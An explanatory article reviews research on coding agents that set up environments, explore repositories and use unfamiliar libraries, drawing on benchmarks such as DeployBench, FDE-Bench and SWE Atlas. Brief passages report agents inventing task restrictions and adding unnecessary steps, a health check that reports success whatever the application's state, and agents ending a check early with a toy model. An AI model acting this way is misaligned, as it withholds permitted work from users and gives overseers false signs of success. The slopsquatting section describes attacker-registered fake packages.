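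But running a toy model doesn't show that the paper's experiment will run. The experiment trains a real language model through a script called run_glue.py, which needs packages from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains libraries for them. The toy model didn't use these packages, so the agent never noticed that they were missing. The verifier tried to run the script for three steps on 64 training examples, but it stopped with an error because Python couldn't find the module "huggingface_hub". To pass, the run also had to produce a file that only AdaLoRA's weight-allocation code writes.

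Most of the agents that stopped early had tried at least part of the real software. Wang and colleagues count only 16 of the 102 as relying on something as slight as an import, a help message or a toy example. That count seems too low, since their table lists no such case for GPT-5.3-Codex, which used a toy model in the AdaLoRA run.

The wording of the task may explain some of these errors. The agent was told to do "a simple smoke test", a quick check that the software works at all, and not to run the full experiments. The prompt didn't specify which experiment the verifier would use. If it had, the agent might have stopped too early less often. However, the prompt required all the dependencies, and the AdaLoRA setup lacked some of them.

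### What counts as success

Other benchmarks use easier checks. EnvBench covers 994 public repositories. A Python setup passes if a program that analyses the code without running it finds every imported package. A Java or Kotlin setup passes if the project compiles, so in all three languages a setup can pass even if the software doesn't work.

Even so, the low scores of GPT-4o's agent loop given above were the best that Eliseeva and colleagues obtained. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had removed every repository that a simple fixed script could set up (16% of the Python candidates and 32% of the rest). The Python check is also strict, because one missing import anywhere in the code counts as failure. When experts wrote scripts for 30 of the Python repositories, their scripts worked for 66.7%, compared with 10.0% for the best agent on the same sample, so perhaps a third of the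 Python tasks are impractical even for people.

Each of SetupBench's 93 tasks starts from a bare Linux system and ends with a command that must succeed. Agents succeeded in 38.9% to 57.4% of the tasks that involved setting up a repository. Arora and colleagues judged 38% to 89% of the agents' actions unnecessary compared with what a skilled person would do. In some runs, the agent also invented task restrictions.

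Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce EnConda-Bench in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*. They insert wrong commands or confusing steps into correct README instructions, then assess the agent's planning, diagnosis, repair and final result separately. This can distinguish an agent that misread an error message from one that understood it but couldn't fix the problem, which a simple pass-or-fail result can't do.

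ResearchEnvBench is the closest benchmark to DeployBench and also checks each task separately. But Wang and colleagues say that its agent works in a container that already has GPU drivers, and that all its tasks use recent AI code in Python. Multi-Docker-Eval belongs to the same family of tests, which Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, describe as centred on a working developer environment. In their own, more demanding benchmark, the agent has to configure an application so that it builds, starts, stays up, answers requests correctly and meets a written specification.

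Scores from these benchmarks aren't comparable because the tasks, models and harnesses all differ. Comparing the results of two criteria on the same runs is more informative, and four studies report the figures needed to do this.

| Study | Looser criterion | Result | Stricter criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five models | No common error in the log | 68% | The experiment also gives the expected output | 29% |
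| Ding and colleagues, seven models | The software builds | 95% | It also runs, behaves correctly and meets the specification | 67% |
| Pan and colleagues, their own system | The test files load | 81% | Average share of tests that pass | 59% |
| Cheng and colleagues, their own system with Claude Opus 4 | The container builds and starts | 91% | The same, weighted by the share of requirements met | 74% |

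The percentages in the first two rows are calculated from the published counts of failures at each stage. In the last two rows, even the stricter figure includes partial successes, so it would be lower if every test or requirement had to pass. The success rate on DeployBench is more than twice as high under the looser criterion.

A loose criterion is easier to apply to many projects. Eliseeva and colleagues chose theirs because it was practical to run on hundreds of repositories, whereas Wang and colleagues had to write a verifier by hand for each of their 51 tasks. But an agent can satisfy a loose criterion without doing the work. Ding and colleagues found that a health check that reports success whatever state the application is in passes their test of whether a service is ready, and only the later tests of the service's behaviour catch the problem.

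### Keeping a record of what the project requires

During a long setup job, an agent has to keep using its history of commands and output to work out what it has installed, what is missing and why. It can lose facts as it does this, such as the right package for "docx". Pan and colleagues built Graph2Env, a system that records this information in a graph, separate from the history.

Each requirement is a node in the graph, with a type such as package, system library, tool, service or setting. Another node represents the goal, such as running the project's tests. An arrow from one node to another means that the first depends on the second. A different kind of link connects an import to the package that supplies it, such as "yaml" to pyyaml. The system marks a node as satisfied or missing if it has evidence, and otherwise leaves it unmarked.

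Graph2Env uses the graph in four steps.

1. Before the agent starts, an ordinary program scans the repository, looks up which packages supply the imports and works out which versions fit together. It tries out doubtful points in a temporary environment. The results form the first version of the graph.
2. The system turns the graph into an installation script. Each requirement that it knows how to install contributes its commands, and if u depends on v, the commands for v come first.
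3. The agent runs the script and then the goal. When something fails, it can look up the relevant part of the graph, make a repair, and record the correction in the graph and the script.
4. Once the goal succeeds, the system runs the finished script in a fresh environment. If the goal fails there, the agent goes back to making repairs.

Pan and colleagues tested Graph2Env on 200 Python repositories, favoring ones that another agent had failed to set up within ten steps. All the agents they compared used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with at most 100 model calls and two hours per repository. Graph2Env got the test files to load in 81.0% of the repositories, compared with 71.5% for Claude Code's harness and 52.5% for SetupX, which reuses experience from earlier setups, as *EnvPilot* (2026) also does. On the 43 hardest repositories, Graph2Env's lead over Claude Code grew from 9.5 points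 to 18.6. It also had a higher average share of passing tests, 59.3% against 50.3%.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the graph. Claude Code failed on 57 repositories and Graph2Env on 38, a difference of 19. In 22 of Claude Code's failures, the installation recipe it submitted didn't build, which happened to Graph2Env only once. The fresh run in step 4 catches this kind of error. Claude Code had no such step and stopped once the tests loaded in the container it had been changing, even if its recipe couldn't reproduce that container. Testing an agent with the fresh run but without the graph would separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues didn't build one, because every part of their system depends on the graph.

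When a different agent, SWE-agent, received the first version of the graph and the script made from it, its success rate at loading test files rose from 50.0% to 62.0%, and its average share of passing tests from 35.6% to 42.4%. So the information collected in advance does help, although the script may have helped as much as the graph. The fresh run also takes time. In 16 of its 38 failures, Graph2Env ran out of time or steps, mostly on machine-learning projects and others with large packages or several services.

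A stronger model may need less of this help. To establish how many tests each repository should have, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 build environments for the same 200 repositories, with three attempts at each. It succeeded on at least 191, although the researchers may have excluded repositories on which it failed.

### Newer models on unseen applications

The best recent evidence comes from FDE-Bench, which Ding and colleagues published in September 2026. They wrote all the applications from scratch, so the repositories were unseen, but the surrounding tools were familiar. These included Docker and Kubernetes, which runs and supervises containers across a group of machines.

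In each of the 136 tasks, the agent receives the source code, a plain-language request and a specification of what the running system must provide. It then writes or repairs the configuration within a limit of 35 to 55 tool calls and 20 to 35 minutes. The grader discards the agent's running system and rebuilds everything from the submitted files, so a service that the agent started by hand doesn't count.

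Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks, Claude-Sonnet-5 72.8%, and GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.9% each. The other three models scored between 52.9% and 66.2%. Each model attempted each task once, and the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance.

Of the 313 failed runs, 52 failed because the software didn't build and 110 because it built but didn't start properly or stay up. In another 97, the software ran but behaved incorrectly, and the other 54 broke some other part of the specification, such as a limit on container image size. So the main obstacle was rarely writing an installation recipe, and more often getting the services to run.

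The agents solved 82.0% of the tasks that required repairing a broken configuration, but only 51.3% of those that required writing one from scratch. The second figure is the better guide to how an agent would do with a project that nobody has set up before. But the two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. All ten tasks that every model failed required a new configuration. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested separately on earlier versions of the tasks, solved four of those ten.

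Human guidance may still help. A junior engineer directing Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, while the model alone solved 18. But this was only one engineer, who also used a more capable harness, and a difference of this size could be due to chance.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.9% on the unseen applications of FDE-Bench but only 47.1% on the mostly well-known research code of DeployBench. If familiarity with the code were the main factor in setup, it should have scored higher on DeployBench. The comparison is rough, because the harnesses, time limits and criteria differ, and the specification in FDE-Bench gives the agent much of what it would otherwise have to infer. Still, the results suggest that outdated libraries, GPU drivers and custom kernels make a project harder to set up than unfamiliar code does.

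## Finding the relevant code

Once a project runs, the agent has to work out which parts of it matter for the task. The median fix in the three Python projects mentioned earlier changes only two files, but the agent doesn't know in advance which two. It can explore the repository on its own, or a separate program can select passages of code and put them in the prompt.

### Searching, reading and running

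An exploring agent usually starts by listing the folders. It then searches the files for a word from the request, often with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given string. After opening a file, it can follow an import to the file that supplies a function, or search for the function's name to find where the program calls it.

Suppose a user of tidegauge complains that the daily chart shows high water an hour late in summer. The agent searches for "chart" and finds the file that draws it. This file gets its readings from a second file, which adds an hour for summer time. Both look correct, so the agent runs the program on a single reading and prints the time at each step. The reading is already an hour ahead when it reaches the second file, because the sensor's driver has made the same correction. The agent had no reason to open the driver until it saw that output.

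Searching for strings works only if the agent can guess a word that the code uses. *Know Before Fix* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator. Sphinx displayed a parameter wrongly if its type contained a space, as in "dict(str, str)". The faulty line was in docfields.py, which separates the type from the parameter's name at the first space. But the issue described the display problem, not the parsing, so searching for its words led to other files. DeepSeek-V3.2, running in mini-SWE-agent, changed a similar-looking line in another file, then tried workarounds in several more as its tests kept failing. It took 117 steps and never opened docfields.py. Unfamiliar names presumably make such detours more common, as the extra exploration in SchrodingerRepo's renamed repositories suggests.

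Following imports and calls doesn't always lead to the right code either. Siegel (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?*, gives the example of kitty, a terminal program written partly in C and partly in Python. When a user types "kitten @ ls" in another terminal, the command reaches the running program through a socket, a channel for passing messages between programs. An agent can't follow a function call through a socket, so it has to find the code that sends the message and the code that receives it, then run both to check that they belong together.

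Reading code uses up an agent's context. Some harnesses let the agent hand part of the search to a sub-agent, which explores in its own context and reports back. Scale Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 96.5% of its runs on questions about codebases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a similar tool, did so in 1.1%.

### Questions about running software

Most benchmarks measure exploration only indirectly, by whether the final repair passes its tests. SWE Atlas Codebase QnA tests exploration separately. The agent must answer a question about how a program behaves, without changing the program's code. Scale Labs published 124 such questions in March 2026, covering 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. Professional engineers studied each project at length, then wrote questions meant to require running the software. They installed the software's dependencies in advance,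 so the benchmark doesn't test setup.

One question is about maddy, a mail server. An administrator has set "max_tries" to a small number, and maddy is trying to deliver mail to a server that doesn't respond. The agent has to give the exact sequence of connection attempts, the length of each timeout, and the log entries that distinguish a retry from the final decision to return the mail to its sender.

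A search for "max_tries" should lead to the code that manages undelivered mail, which should show when maddy tries again and when it gives up. The timeouts are harder to determine by reading, because they can come from maddy's settings, a networking library or the operating system. The question is also ambiguous, because an unresponsive server can ignore the connection request or accept it and then send nothing, and the two cases may produce different delays and log messages. The agent therefore needs to create an unresponsive server, start maddy with a test configuration, send a message and compare the times in the log.

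Each question has a checklist of facts, 10.5 on average in the final version. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checks the answer for each fact separately, and the answer counts as correct only if it contains all of them.

This standard is strict. In one question, agents had to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user in SimpleLogin, an email alias service. According to Scale Labs, GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. It found the cause and reproduced the error, but its answer failed because it hadn't tested what happens when no contact matches, which the checklist also required. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code, earned a third of the points. The engineers left the questions vague on purpose, so some failures may reflect a different idea of what a full answer includes, although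 three experts reviewed each checklist to remove excessive demands.

At launch, the best result was 31.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 each scored 29.0% in the SWE-agent harness. With only 124 questions, the margin of error was about 8.5 points either way. By the end of May 2026, GPT-5.5 led Scale Labs' leaderboard with 45.4% in Codex, while GPT-5.4 had 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent. By August, five months after launch, the data company Mercor, which also lists the benchmark, showed a top score of 52.7%.

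On 28 July, Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models in mini-SWE-agent from 250 to 500 to give them more room to explore. The announcement doesn't compare scores under the two limits. The launch results suggest that the higher limit would have had a modest direct effect on the models of the time. For most of them, fewer than 15% of runs ended without an answer, whatever the reason, and GPT-5.2, which explored the most, averaged a little over 120 steps. Newer models may explore for longer, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those from before the change.

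Running the software does matter. When Scale Labs let agents search and view files but not run commands, Opus 4.6's score fell from 29.0% to 16.1% and GPT-5.2's from 29.0% to 17.7%. (The comparison labels the second model GPT-5.2 Codex, but its 29.0% matches the plain model's score.) Both models still answered more than half as many questions as before, so a good share of the questions can be answered without running anything. Part of the drop may also come from losing the command line's flexible search commands.

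Scale Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the checklist items that the top models missed, and found that weaknesses differed between models. The GPT models mostly ran experiments but left out part of the answer. The Claude models' most common fault, at 46% of missed items, was a lack of evidence from the running program. They explained the code even when the question asked for observed behaviour. Some of these explanations may have been correct, in which case the agent understood the code but hadn't checked its understanding.

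Siegel (2026) concludes in *SWE Atlas is Complete* that stronger agents investigate more. Models score higher in their makers' own harnesses than in a generic one, and they search, read and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much. But those harnesses also differ in other ways, so the extra exploration may not fully explain the higher scores. Siegel also reports that successive versions of Claude Opus rose from about 17% to 49% in eight months on a subset of 30 questions. The last of these versions, Opus 4.7, scored 40.3% on the full set.

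### How unfamiliar the repositories are

The questions were new at launch, so no model could have memorized the answers. But they are about repositories that Scale Labs describes as well-known and public, including that of the monitoring program Grafana. Models may have been trained on this code, so Codebase QnA shows how well agents investigate a complicated system but is weaker evidence of how they would manage in one they had never seen.

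Scale Labs' test for memorized solutions doesn't settle this. It covers the two other parts of SWE Atlas, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and test writing, because an answer in prose has no reference patch to compare with. For each successful patch, Scale Labs took the set of lines the agent added, A, and the set the reference solution added, B, and computed their Jaccard similarity:

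J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between an agent's patch and the reference patch is the number of added lines that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. A copied solution would score close to 1. On refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11. Scale Labs takes the refactoring figures to mean that the agents share a third to half of their added lines with the reference. That understates the overlap, because the denominator includes lines from both patches. If the two patches are equally long, a similarity of 0.35 means that they share about half their lines, and 0.51 means about two-thirds.

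That much overlap doesn't imply memorization either. Refactoring mostly rearranges existing code, and 64% of these tasks prescribe the new code's interface, so two programmers working independently would also write many identical lines. The low figures for test writing are more reassuring, but an agent that had memorized a project's layout and none of its patches would easily pass this check.

Mercor has an extended version of Codebase QnA with 50 unpublished questions. The top score on that version is 40.0%, compared with 52.7% on the public set. The gap could mean that the public questions have become easier for models trained after March 2026, or just that Mercor's questions are harder.

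### Letting a retriever choose

A retriever searches the repository before the model starts. It cuts the repository into short passages and indexes them. Given an issue, it ranks the passages and puts the top ones in the prompt. Some retrievers rank passages by the words they share with the issue, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding retriever could in principle find Sphinx's docfields.py even though the issue used different words.

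Retrieval uses little compute because it needs only one call to the model, and it works for models too weak to run an agent loop. But the model can't get more code once the passages are chosen. An exploring agent that finds a suspicious import can open the imported file, whereas a model using retrieval has to infer the file's contents if they weren't among the passages.

Developers often tune retrievers for file recall, the share of tasks in which the selected passages include one from the file that needs editing. A second passage from the same file can't raise file recall, but a passage from another file might. So if there is room for 12 passages, the best policy by this measure is to take one from each of 12 files.

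In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) show that this policy can lower the resolve rate. They gave models issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 12 retrieved passages per issue and no tools, and the models had one attempt to write the repair. In one condition, the retriever kept only the best passage from each file, so the prompt covered about 12 files. In the other, it kept the 12 best passages regardless of file, and these usually came from about five files. The first condition included the right file more often (87.8% of prompts, versus 80.6%), but GPT-5.6 Sol resolved fewer tasks in it (39.2%, versus 46.8%).

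Of the 108 tasks on which the two conditions gave different outcomes, 73 were resolved only with several passages per file and 35 only with one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The table gives resolve rates in percent. The "combined" retriever uses embeddings, shared words and links between pieces of code.

| Model | Retriever | One passage per file | Several per file | Difference |
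|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Combined | 39.2 | 46.8 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Combined | 13.0 | 19.2 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Combined | 9.2 | 12.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Embeddings only | 41.5 | 47.2 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | BM25 | 37.2 | 34.0 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, able to open files | Combined | 65.9 | 64.5 | −1.4 |

The likely explanation is that a model needs to see the lines it has to change, and a prompt can include the right file without including those lines. Prompts with one passage per file contained on average 9.0% of the lines that the human repair changed, compared with 17.9% for prompts with several passages per file. In 60 of the 73 tasks resolved only with several passages per file, both prompts had included the right file. The BM25 results also fit this explanation, because the extra passages raised the share of relevant lines only from 5.9% to 8.8%, which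 may not have made up for the files BM25 lost.

Adkins and Trapaidze can't rule out that fewer files also help by leaving less irrelevant code to distract the model. The DeepSeek result is less certain because the model often failed to produce a patch, and the difference wasn't statistically significant among tasks where it produced one in both conditions. The embeddings-only result is also uncertain once the analysis accounts for the tasks coming from just 12 repositories.

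Allowing more passages didn't close the gap. With Qwen3.6-27B, the gap was 4.8 points with 4 passages and 9.2 points with 40. It disappeared only when the model could open files itself, as Claude Sonnet 5 could in the last row of the table. That test was large enough to detect a difference of about 4.5 points. It used a different model from the others, but the result makes sense because an agent that has the right file but the wrong lines can read the rest of the file. Retrieval settings therefore matter most for systems that can't open files themselves.

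These results may underestimate how much missing code hurts performance in an unseen repository. When the prompt included one passage per file but left out the right file, GPT-5.6 Sol still resolved 9 of 60 tasks. The model had to quote existing code exactly to edit it, so it must have either made the repair in a different file or recalled the text of a file it hadn't been shown. It couldn't recall code that was absent from its training data.

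### Asking questions before editing

An agent that starts editing early can commit to the wrong part of the code, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in Sphinx. Lin and colleagues built ACQUIRE, which investigates the code before editing it. One model reads the issue and writes two questions about the repository. For each question, a separate agent explores the code without changing it and writes an answer that cites files and functions. A third agent then receives the issue, both questions and their answers, and makes the repair.

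The questions can be about how a mechanism works, what rules an interface follows, where something is, or how an outside library or standard behaves. For the Sphinx bug, ACQUIRE generated a question about how the program extracts a parameter's type. The answering agent first looked in the same misleading places as before, then widened its search and found docfields.py. The repair took 52 steps instead of 117, excluding the steps spent on the answers.

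On SWE-bench Verified, ACQUIRE raised DeepSeek-V3.2's pass@1 from 66.4% to 70.8% and GPT-5-mini's from 58.4% to 62.2%. For DeepSeek, the average cost per issue rose from 5.5 to 7.3 cents and the time from 815 to 1,042 seconds. GPT-5-mini's cost more than doubled, from 2.4 to 5.4 cents, and its time rose from 187 to 302 seconds.

With ACQUIRE, DeepSeek solved 44 issues that it had failed without it, and failed 22 that it had solved. That split would be unusual if the questions had no effect. But the true gain is probably somewhat smaller than the reported one, because Lin and colleagues chose two questions per issue after trying one, two and three on the same benchmark. With one or three questions, DeepSeek scored 69.0%, a gain of 2.6 points.

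Extra exploration alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When an agent explored the repository in advance and proposed a repair, with no questions to answer, DeepSeek scored 66.0%, slightly below its score without any help. Letting the model ask any question, without the four types, gave 67.0%. So most of the gain depends on asking the right kind of question. Lin and colleagues derived their four types from failed tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which uses the same 12 repositories as SWE-bench Verified, so the types may suit other projects less well.

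Simply pointing to suspicious code was less reliable. LocAgent follows a graph of imports, calls and inheritance to rank likely locations. It raised DeepSeek's score by 2.4 points but lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.6. CoSIL, which searches a graph of function calls, raised DeepSeek's score by 2.3 points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 3.2. Lin and colleagues suggest that a weaker model can't always infer why a location matters, and that the list then misleads it.

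Answers can also mislead, even when true. Reviewers checked 232 of ACQUIRE's answers against the code and found the main claim unsupported in only two. Lin and colleagues blame the answers for five of the 22 issues that DeepSeek no longer solved. Nine of the ten answers in those five cases were correct, but they described code near the bug rather than the bug itself, and the repairing agent kept working there.

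## Using unfamiliar libraries and APIs

An agent that has found the right file may still have to use a library it has never seen. It may not know which functions are in the library's API, the set of functions that other software can call. It may also call a real function incorrectly, or call each function correctly but combine them in a way that doesn't complete the task.

All three happen with ndonnx, a Python library from 2024 for building machine-learning models out of array operations. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) shows a solution that calls an "average" function, which NumPy has but ndonnx doesn't. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) shows one that calls ndonnx's "where" function with only a condition. NumPy allows this, but ndonnx also needs the two values to choose between. The model probably based both calls on NumPy. Another solution in *Learning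 from Execution* had to scale each row of a table to a given average. It treated the row's sum as its average, so the code ran but gave the wrong result.

The usual way to help a model use an unfamiliar library is to retrieve passages from the library's manual and add them to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three retrievers, which found only 4% to 23% of the functions the tasks required. With so few of the right functions retrieved, models sometimes did worse than they did without retrieval. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 20.4% of the ndonnx tasks without retrieval and 15.0% with the simplest retriever.

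### What perfect documentation achieves

A better retriever would help only if models can use the documentation it finds. To test whether they can, Zhang and colleagues left out the retriever and put the arguments and description of every function the task required into each prompt. They wrote two sets of tasks, NdonnxEval with 169 tasks for ndonnx and NumbaEval with 187 for numba-cuda, a library for running Python code on Nvidia's GPUs. The average task requires 4.6 functions in NdonnxEval and 6.7 in NumbaEval, and has about nine tests.

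The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, perfect documentation | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, perfect documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 8.13 | 13.10 | 15.86 | 30.36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.59 | 17.97 | 20.36 | 38.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.04 | 24.97 | 23.37 | 52.60 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 35.88 | 44.22 | 27.99 | 48.58 |
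| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.95 | 39.04 | 27.22 | 37.87 |

Even with perfect documentation, every model but one failed more than half the tasks in both sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with using the functions, not with finding out about them.

One failure by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B shows how this happens. The task was to multiply every element of an array by a number, and the prompt described two functions. The first, ndonnx.asarray, converts ordinary data, such as a NumPy array, into an ndonnx array. The second, ndonnx.multiply, multiplies element by element, and its description says that at least one input must be an ndonnx array. The model wrote a function that called ndonnx.multiply with the right number of arguments but did not convert either input first. Neither was an ndonnx array when the test ran, so the program stopped with an error that repeated the requirement.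 Converting the first input with ndonnx.asarray would have fixed it. The model may have left out the conversion because the function's header labelled that input as an "Array".

Zhang and colleagues also measured such errors directly, in three of the smaller models. Giving the models perfect documentation, rather than none, cut the share of ndonnx calls to functions that don't exist from 26.3% to 1.6%, and the share of calls that broke a function's declared list of arguments from 5.1% to 2.6%. But the average solution still used only 46.9% of the required functions, up from 21.1%. Leaving one out isn't always a mistake, since a program can sometimes do the same work in its own code. Still, documentation seems to largely solve the problem of knowing which functions exist and to help much less with combining them.

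The NumbaEval results are weaker evidence than they look because the library isn't wholly unfamiliar. It continues the GPU part of Numba, a much older library. The three smaller models could rarely recall its functions' exact arguments (7.3% of the time at best, compared with 0.2% for ndonnx), but they may have known the general style. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with other models and included starter code in the prompt, Qwen3-32B solved 52.9% of the NumbaEval tasks without documentation and 53.5% with it. They found that the tasks and starter code often contained enough hints for a model that knew GPU programming to solve them. On NdonnxEval, documentation raised their three models' scores by 21 to 33 points. Documentation may therefore help most when the library is least familiar, although every model still scored below 60% with it.

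All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote each solution in one pass without running it. That is a serious limitation, because most failures produced an error that an agent would have seen and could have tried to fix. With perfect documentation, 77% to 86% of the smaller models' failed solutions stopped with an error, going by the published shares of solutions that ran and that passed. The share an agent would have repaired is unknown, because its next attempt might have hit another error or produced a wrong answer.

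Current agents can evidently do a lot without complete recall of an API. The team behind the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) ranks agents on 63 runs of Rails work. Claude Opus 5 completed 58, yet it scored 35% on recalling Rails' API, the highest of any model. That score presumably reflects what a model knows without looking anything up. But Rails is old and thoroughly documented, so these agents already had plenty of related knowledge.

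### Practice tasks

If the documentation isn't enough, a model could practise using the library. There is usually little existing code that uses a private library, so Zhang and colleagues built PriCoder, which has a model generate exercises from the documentation and then trains the model on them.

1. The system picks one to five functions and asks the model to write a task that uses them, along with a solution. It favours functions that few exercises cover so far. A function that appears in c accepted exercises gets the weight 1/(c + 1)^0.7, so one with nine exercises is a fifth as likely to come up as one with none.
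2. It gives the model two or three finished exercises and asks for a new one that combines them. This matters because a model that simply receives the whole manual tends to write easy tasks. In a trial with DeepSeek-V3, 74% of such exercises used fewer than four functions.
3. It discards any solution that isn't valid Python or fails tests that the model has written for it. A language model then judges whether the task is realistic and the solution does what it should.
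4. It fine-tunes the model on the exercises that remain, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

Running the code rules out far more solutions than the judge does. Only 15% to 44% of the valid ndonnx solutions passed their tests, and the judge accepted nearly all of those.

Training with PriCoder raised the pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 scores of three small models by 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points. The pass@1 gains ranged from 13.5 to 27.8 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, rose from 23.4% to 48.0% on NdonnxEval. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, the trained model without documentation beat the untrained model with perfect documentation. Giving the trained model perfect documentation raised pass@1 further in all six.

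The models seem to have learned the library and not just the style of the tasks. Training on the numba-cuda exercises left Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on NdonnxEval, which tests a different library, almost unchanged at 23.6%. Training on the libraries' source code cut the same model's score on NumbaEval from 16.0% to 2.4%. A model apparently learns to use a library from examples of its use, not from its source code.

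Generating the ndonnx exercises and training on them took 16 to 28 hours per model on a server with eight GPUs. The training also lowered scores on two sets of ordinary programming tasks by up to about 6 points, though usually less. Because it changes the model's weights, an agent can't use it when it encounters a new library in the middle of a job. It is an option for a company that runs its own model and expects to use the same library for a long time.

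### Guidelines learned from running code

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach with MemCoder, which stores what the model learns in an external memory instead of changing its weights. After each task, the system runs the model's code and saves it in memory as an example if it passes. If it fails, a language model reads the error, judges which function calls caused it and writes a short guideline for avoiding the mistake.

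The memory has entries for single functions, for pairs in which one function's output feeds the other, and for whole tasks. When a new task arrives, the system looks up the entries for the functions that a retriever has found and adds them to the prompt. It also looks for similar past tasks and ranks them by

similarity × (passes + 1) / (passes + failures + 2)

where passes and failures count what happened when the system used that entry before. A new entry starts with a factor of 1/2. After three passes and no failures, the factor is 4/5.

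One entry covers the mistake in the ndonnx.multiply example. A model had called ndonnx.greater_equal on ordinary data, and the error led to a guideline for converting such inputs with ndonnx.asarray first. On a later task, the model with only documentation made the same mistake, while the model with the guideline passed.

MemCoder raised pass@1 by an average of 18.41 points over retrieval alone across five models, three retrievers and both benchmarks. LLaMA3.1-8B rose from 6.3% to 46.0% on NumbaEval with the simplest retriever, while GLM-4-Plus gained only 2.1 points with a different retriever.

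On the three small models that both papers tested, MemCoder with its best retriever scored about as high as PriCoder or higher. But the comparison isn't fair, because MemCoder learned from the results of earlier solutions on the benchmark's own tests, which PriCoder never had access to. Other memory systems that received the same feedback did much worse, so the feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. Still, an agent in a private codebase would need good tests of its own to learn this much.

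It also isn't clear that most of the improvement comes from the written guidelines. When Li and colleagues removed the entries for whole tasks, LLaMA3.1-8B's score on NumbaEval fell from 46.0% to 15.9%. Those entries include complete working solutions, and the 187 tasks, all on one library, may resemble each other more than a programmer's daily tasks do. For GLM-4-Plus, the entries for single functions mattered more, and removing them lowered its score from 71.1% to 53.5%. Those entries also contain code as well as guidelines. Experiments with unfamiliar languages, which the next section covers, found that helper code transfers where written advice does not. The guidelines can also be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 150 of the system's judgments and guidelines by hand and found 80.8% of them correct on average.

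### Library versions

A new release can make a familiar library partly unfamiliar. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write code for a particular version. Each of its 328 problems specifies a version of one of 26 Python libraries and depends on something that changed between releases. In one, the model has to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the chart's smoothing with the parameter "bw", which that version had replaced with "bw_method" and "bw_adjust".

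The best models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems in one pass. Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Letting it see the error from a visible test and try again raised the score to 63.4% on separate hidden tests. Error feedback therefore helped GPT-4.1 somewhat more than documentation did, and it helped GPT-4.1-mini even more, raising its score from 44.2% to 68.0%. Some of the test messages may have been more helpful than ordinary errors. In the Seaborn problem, the failed test's message named the two correct parameters.

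The versions in these problems date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The models had to pick the right version from several they remembered, which is a different problem from using a release that came out after training. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the second problem by using releases of ndonnx and numba-cuda from December 2025 and February 2026.

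Problems that required a newly added feature were the hardest in *GitChameleon 2.0*, with success rates of 25% to 50% in one pass. An agent finds out that a release has removed a function when the old code fails, as with NumPy's "float" in tidegauge, but if a release adds a better function, the old code still works and nothing prompts the agent to look for the new one. An agent can avoid missing new functions by checking which version is installed and reading its release notes, or the documentation and code inside the installed package, which match that version. A web search may turn up instructions for a different version.

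### Packages that don't exist

Models also invent whole packages. If an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installer reports an error and the agent can look for the right one. But an attacker can collect names that models tend to make up and publish malicious packages under them, a practice known as slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the user's machine.

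*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five leading models of 2026 name packages that don't exist, using 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript requests. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named weren't on the official registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The commercial models of 2024 had about the same rate, so the best models have hardly improved. Open-weight models were worse than commercial ones in 2024, but that gap has closed.

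All five models invented the same 104 package names, which makes attacks easier. An earlier version of the paper counted 127 shared names, but 26 of those were correct import names for packages with a different name, the same mismatch that causes errors when agents install "docx".

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting these names on a large scale. The researchers accidentally left their list of invented names public for six months. In that time people registered about 1% of the names on it, a rate no higher than for names that weren't on the list. But at least 23 of the packages the models suggested had once contained malware, which the registries later removed, and after the experiment someone registered another invented name with malware.

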